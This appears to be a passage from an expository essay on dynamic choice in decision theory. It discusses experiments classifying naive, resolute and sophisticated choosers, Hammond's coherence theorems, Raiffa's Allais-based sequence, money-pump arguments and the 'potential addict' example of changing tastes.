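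Later experiments, with one exception, also found that many people are resolute. Hey and Panaccione asked 71 people in Rome to divide €40 between two chances, and then to divide whatever they had won between two more. They added a fourth type, "myopic" (which elsewhere usually means naive), for people who treat each decision as if it were the last. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Bari in which students had to guess the probabilities from a display of coloured squares. The researchers counted people who obeyed expected utility theory as a separate type and had no naive type.

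| Experiment | People | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 50 | 50% | 40% | 10% | – | – |
| Hey and Panaccione | 71 | 13% | 55% | 23% | 10% | – |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid group | 58 | – | 36% | 2% | 5% | 57% |

The exception is Georgalos (2016), who also studied choices with unknown probabilities. Among people whose choices were affected by not knowing the probabilities, he found that most were sophisticated and few were naive or resolute. The classification of individuals is also uncertain. When Hey and Panaccione required one type to fit significantly better than the rest, they could not classify about half of the subjects, although most of those they could classify were resolute.

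Hey and Lotito tested choice under risk, as did Hey and Panaccione, while the other two experiments tested choice with unknown probabilities. Nobody's tastes changed between the first decision and the second, and turning down £30 for a good chance of £50 is very different from giving up a drug one has come to crave. The choices also can't show why a student kept to her plan. The economist Mark Machina described an agent whose preferences depend partly on the risks she has already run, so that having risked getting nothing affects how much she now wants the £50. Lotito treats this agent as equivalent to McClennen's, and in these decision trees the two would behave alike. But Machina's agent does what she prefers at the time, so a student whom Hey and Lotito classed as resolute may not have been resisting any wish to abandon her plan.

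## Does the example support the claim that rational agents must have coherent preferences?

People who defend coherence arguments hold that an agent whose preferences lack a certain structure will sometimes do badly by its own standards over a series of choices. They conclude that a rational agent's preferences must have that structure, which may be an ordering (a complete and transitive ranking) or the stronger structure that expected utility theory requires. The potential addict seems to be an example, since no ordering fits his choices and he ends up with b or c when he wanted a.

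### Hammond's theorems

Hammond published his own coherence argument in 1977, a year after the potential addict example. Economists often treat a long series of decisions as a single choice of policy for all time. According to the abstract on the University of Warwick page, Hammond asked when an agent's choices among policies could be extended to consistent step-by-step choices in a decision tree of any shape. For an individual, the abstract says, this is possible if and only if the choices correspond to an ordering. A 1988 paper extended the argument to risk. In 1997 Hammond restated the postulates as follows.

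- **Unrestricted domain:** the agent has a way of choosing at every choice node of every finite decision tree.
- **Separability** (Hammond's "dynamic consistency"): at a later node, the agent chooses as it would if the tree began there.
- **Consequentialism:** the outcomes it chooses depend only on which outcomes are available, not on the shape of the tree.

To see how an ordering follows, suppose an agent choosing once among several outcomes picks x. Now suppose the agent can reach x and another outcome, y, only by going on to a second choice, while the other outcomes remain available at the start. The same outcomes are available as before, so by consequentialism the agent must still end with x. It therefore goes on to the second choice and picks x there, and by separability it would also pick x over y if those were the only options from the start. So an outcome chosen from a large set is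 also chosen over each of the others in a pairwise choice.

Transitivity then follows. Suppose the agent picks x over y and y over z. When offered all three, it can't pick y, because it picks x over y, or z, because it picks y over z. It must therefore pick x, so it also picks x over z. (Hammond's proof also covers ties.) The decision tree in this proof has the same shape as the potential addict's.

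The independence axiom needs a tree with a chance node and one later choice:

```
                 probability p            +---- X
             +------------------- choice -+
             |                            +---- Y
   chance ---+
             |   probability 1 - p
             +--------------------------------- Q
```

Suppose the agent would choose X over Y if those were the only options. By separability it also chooses X in this tree, so it gets X with probability p and Q otherwise. Now suppose it instead chooses at the start between two lotteries, "X with probability p, otherwise Q" and "Y with probability p, otherwise Q". These are the same lotteries the tree offered, so by consequentialism it must choose the one with X. The same reasoning works for Y. Mixing X and Y with Q therefore can't change the agent's preference between them, which is what the independence axiom requires.

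The probability p must be above zero. If it were zero, both tickets would be Q, and the agent would have to be indifferent between any X and Y. Hammond calls this conclusion absurd and, in the simplest version, avoids it by removing branches with zero probability.

An agent can satisfy all this without maximising expected utility. For example, someone might always minimise her risk of death and consider money only to break ties. No sum would compensate her for the slightest extra risk, so no ordinary utility function represents her preferences. Hammond excludes such agents with a continuity condition, roughly that behaviour should not change abruptly when probabilities change slightly, which leaves only expected utility maximisers.

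The postulates do not restrict what the agent wants. A man satisfies all of them if he ranks addiction first throughout his life, starts the drug and never stops. Hammond accepts that behaviour can satisfy the postulates and still seem clearly irrational.

### Which standards does the addict fail?

The man has the same outcomes available whether he settles everything at n0 or chooses again at n1. Only the resolute agent gets a in both cases, so the naive and sophisticated agents violate consequentialism, as Hammond points out. The resolute agent violates separability instead.

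The example does not establish that rational agents must have coherent preferences. A coherence argument needs an agent that does badly by its own standards, and the potential addict's standards change halfway through. The naive agent does badly only by the tastes at n0. The sophisticated agent gets a worse outcome than a by both sets of tastes only if the addict is glad to have started, which the example leaves open.

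Hammond's theorem also assumes that a single choice function assigns chosen outcomes to each set of available ones, regardless of when the agent chooses or what condition he is in. This assumption fails in the example. From the set containing a and b, the man picks a at n0 and b at n1. Because he is never indifferent between them, no such function can describe both choices. Yet each of his rankings, taken alone, is a proper ordering.

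Hammond recommends elsewhere describing outcomes more fully, but here that removes the contradiction only if the date of the choice is part of the outcome. If a is redescribed as "stopping while craving the drug", the man still prefers it to addiction at n0 but not at n1. Including the date means that he is choosing from different sets at n0 and n1, so the theorem no longer requires the two choices to agree.

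The example illustrates the theorem well but gives little reason to accept its postulates. If a drug changes a man's tastes, he may be unlucky or foolish, but calling him irrational for having had two rankings requires a separate argument that tastes ought not to change in this way.

### A reversal with fixed tastes

A fairer test of the coherence argument would keep the agent's tastes fixed. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed such a test in 1968, using two choices that the economist Maurice Allais had made famous, and Lotito gives the figures.

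| | Safer option | Riskier option | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | safer |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | riskier |

No expected utility maximiser makes both of the usual choices. If u is the utility of money, taking the certain million means that

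u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtract 0.89 u($1m) from both sides and add 0.89 u($0), and this becomes

0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0),

which favours the safer option in the second choice too.

Raiffa turned these choices into a sequence. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed prize, Q. A white ball lets the agent choose between $1 million for certain (X) and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing (Y). This is the tree above with p = 0.11. At 8.55 the agent announces what she will choose if the ball is white. She draws at 9.00 and, if the ball is white, chooses at 9.05.

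Suppose an orange ball pays nothing. At 8.55, planning on Y gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning on X gives her an 11% chance of $1 million. With the usual preferences, she plans on Y. Then she draws a white ball and must choose between a certain million and a gamble that might leave her with nothing. If she prefers the certain million, she abandons her plan.

Someone who would rather gamble at that point keeps to her plan in this tree, but not in the tree where an orange ball pays $1 million. There, she plans at 8.55 to choose X, because it guarantees her $1 million, but switches to Y at 9.05. So anyone with the usual preferences who chooses naively will abandon her plan in one of the two trees.

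Her tastes have not changed. She has learned that the ball is white, but her plan already covered that case. Hammond noted in 1997 that such preferences almost reproduce the potential addict's, once there is a third option ranked between the two plans. In the tree where orange pays nothing, let the third option pay $1 million if she draws white, an 11% chance, plus one dollar whichever ball she draws. The naive agent turns it down to try for the $5 million, then takes the million if she draws white. She ends up one dollar worse off than if she had taken the third option, whichever ball she draws.

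This is a much better case for coherence than the drug example, because the agent loses by standards she holds throughout. The sophisticated agent foresees the switch and avoids losing the dollar by taking the third option. But she too ends up with something she likes less than the 10% chance of $5 million, which she would have chosen if a single ticket had offered it.

### Risks already run

The naive agent reconsiders her choice at 9.05 as though the rest of the tree had never existed. In 1989 Machina proposed a way out by denying that a rational agent has to do this. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) follows Machina in calling the practice "snipping" the tree at the current node. Machina also calls it consequentialism, but it corresponds to separability, not to Hammond's condition of that name. Lotito explains that, in Machina's view, a risk the agent has already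 borne is gone in the sense of "consumed", but that does not make it irrelevant.

At 9.05 Machina's agent still takes into account the 89% chance of getting nothing, so she compares a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million, as she did at 8.55, and chooses Y. McClennen's resolute agent also chooses Y, because that was the plan. Both agents violate separability, but they keep to their plans and don't lose the dollar.

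In 1992 Hammond objected that the main alternatives to expected utility can lead people to revise their plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened". This is a good objection to the naive agent, but not to Machina's or McClennen's agents, because they carry out their plans.

In 1997 Hammond raised a more troublesome problem for them, about incomplete preferences. Suppose a couple are choosing a holiday. One loves beaches and the other mountains, both prefer hotels to hostels, and each cares more about the scenery than the lodging. They reject a place only if another available one is better for both. One road leads to a beach hotel and a mountain hostel, and the other to a mountain hotel and a beach hostel. If they take the first road, they may end up at the mountain hostel, because the beach hotel is better for only one of them. Yet both would have preferred the mountain hotel on the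 other road. To avoid this they have to remember what they passed up, but Hammond then asks whether they had already passed up something better before they reached the fork.

Machina's agent faces the same question. If a risk she ran at nine o'clock still matters five minutes later, perhaps every risk she has ever run matters too. She could count only the risks she has run since making her plan, which is roughly what a resolute agent does, but she would need a reason for starting there.

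Hammond's more recent papers exclude resolute choice by definition. In the 2026 paper, Hammond specifies what the agent does at each node without reference to any earlier plan, which makes behaviour dynamically consistent "by construction". This framework cannot describe a resolute agent, and it gives such an agent no reason to stop being resolute.

### Money pumps

In a money pump, an agent pays for a series of trades that leaves her where she began, but poorer. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. She has tea, and a trader charges her a penny to exchange it for juice, another to exchange the juice for coffee, and a third to exchange the coffee for tea. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) bases his defence of expected utility on arguments of this kind, though for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

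Hammond was unconvinced by money pumps in 1997. The trader can take all the woman's money only if she keeps paying at least some minimum amount for each exchange as she gets poorer. If the amounts shrink fast enough, she loses money repeatedly without going bankrupt. The argument also treats money as separate from everything else she buys. And it concerns choices between two things at a time, so it does not explain why preferences between pairs should govern her choice from a larger set.

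Another objection is that she could foresee the offers. If the trader leaves as soon as she refuses one, she can reason backwards from the last. She would accept tea for her coffee, so trading her juice for coffee would leave her with tea. She prefers juice to tea, so she keeps the juice, and she has paid a penny for something she wanted.

*Money Pump with Foresight* gives a pump that works despite this reasoning, because the trader makes three offers whatever she does, each time offering the drink she prefers to the one she has. She will accept the last offer. If she has juice at the second offer, she will end with tea if she accepts and coffee if she refuses. She prefers tea to coffee, so she accepts. The first offer gives her the same choice between ending with tea and ending with coffee, so she accepts that too. She ends with her own tea and has paid threepence, although she foresaw every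 step.

One weakness of backward reasoning is that it assumes the agent would still trust herself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also avoid it in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, with a pump that works on people who treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones.

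A resolute agent can escape all these pumps by deciding at the start not to complete the cycle. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. Its drawback is that the woman must at some point refuse an exchange she would prefer to make. Whether refusing is irrational is the same question as whether the addict should stop at n1, so a money pump cannot settle it.

The potential addict's preferences are never cyclic at any one time, so a trader has to exploit the change in his tastes. Suppose doctors have already put him on the drug, on a prescription that renews automatically. A clinic offers to cancel the prescription for a fee at n0 and to restore it for another fee at n1. The naive agent pays both fees and ends with b, which he could have had without paying. The sophisticated agent knows he would restore the prescription, so he doesn't pay to cancel it. The resolute agent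 pays to cancel it, doesn't restore it, and gets a.

Now suppose the prescription will lapse unless the man pays to renew it at n1. The sophisticated agent knows that he would pay, so at n0 he would give the clinic up to 10, on the earlier scale, for a binding promise not to offer him a renewal. He could have had the same outcome free by refusing the renewal, as the resolute agent does. He therefore fits Elga and Gustafsson's description of the victims of a money pump, who give up, for no gain, "what they could have kept for free". He can reply that he could not have kept it, given what he would want at n1.

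The naive addict is easy to exploit, the sophisticated one will pay for protection from himself, and the resolute one is safe if he can stop. It is less clear that losing money in these cases is a sign of irrationality. A landlord who charges Ann to turn the heating up and Ben to turn it down profits from two reasonable people, and the clinic profits in much the same way from the man at n0 and the man at n1. *Money Pump with Foresight* also questions whether being exploitable proves an agent irrational, comparing such agents with people who lose bets because their present beliefs differ from those they expect to have later.

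### Changing tastes in Hammond's later work

Hammond has kept his main conclusion since 1997 but changed his argument for it. In *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, Hammond and Zank (2013) split the argument into separability and two conditions on plans. Nobody with the addict's tastes can satisfy all three, so this framework can only represent a change of taste like the addict's as a violation.

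Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, introduces predictable regret with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, but if he already had the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. He would regret a mistake he could have noticed beforehand, unlike someone who takes a good gamble and loses. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid all such regret in every finite decision tree if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and the sure-thing principle, a similar condition for events without known probabilities.

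It is hard to say what the potential addict should predictably regret. At n0 he can see that continuing would be disastrous by his present tastes, but at n1 he will be glad to continue. Hammond's framework lets preferences depend on events, as when someone wants an umbrella only if it rains. But the agent's own decisions do not count as events, so starting the drug cannot change his ranking. We could instead treat the craving as an event that might or might not follow. The sure-thing principle would then require him, once the craving came, to rank continuing and stopping as he had ranked them in advance for that case. At n0 he wanted to stop even if he came to crave the drug, so he would still have to want to stop.

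Hammond's 2025 working paper, an earlier version of the 2026 one, deals with decision trees that gain branches nobody foresaw. The agent assigns a probability to an unforeseen event and roughly estimates how good or bad it would be. Suppose a sailor who has never heard of the Sirens values the short route at 10 and the detour at 6. If he allows a 10% chance of some unknown trouble on the short route, and rates it at −40, the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so he takes the detour. Hammond shows that his earlier results still hold when such estimates replace the missing parts of a tree.

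Hammond counted preferences like Machina's as irrational in 2022, but in the 2025 paper he allows a consequence to include what the agent could have chosen, and notes that this accommodates such preferences. The theorem still holds, but it excludes much less behaviour than it seemed to.

Hammond applies growing trees to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent. Paul distinguishes learning something one could not have learned otherwise from acquiring different core preferences. A growing tree represents the learning better than the change in preferences, because when new outcomes appear, Hammond extends the agent's utility function to cover them and leaves its values for the old outcomes unchanged. The potential addict knows about a, b and c from the start, but his ranking of two of them changes. Adding branches to the tree does not represent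 that change.
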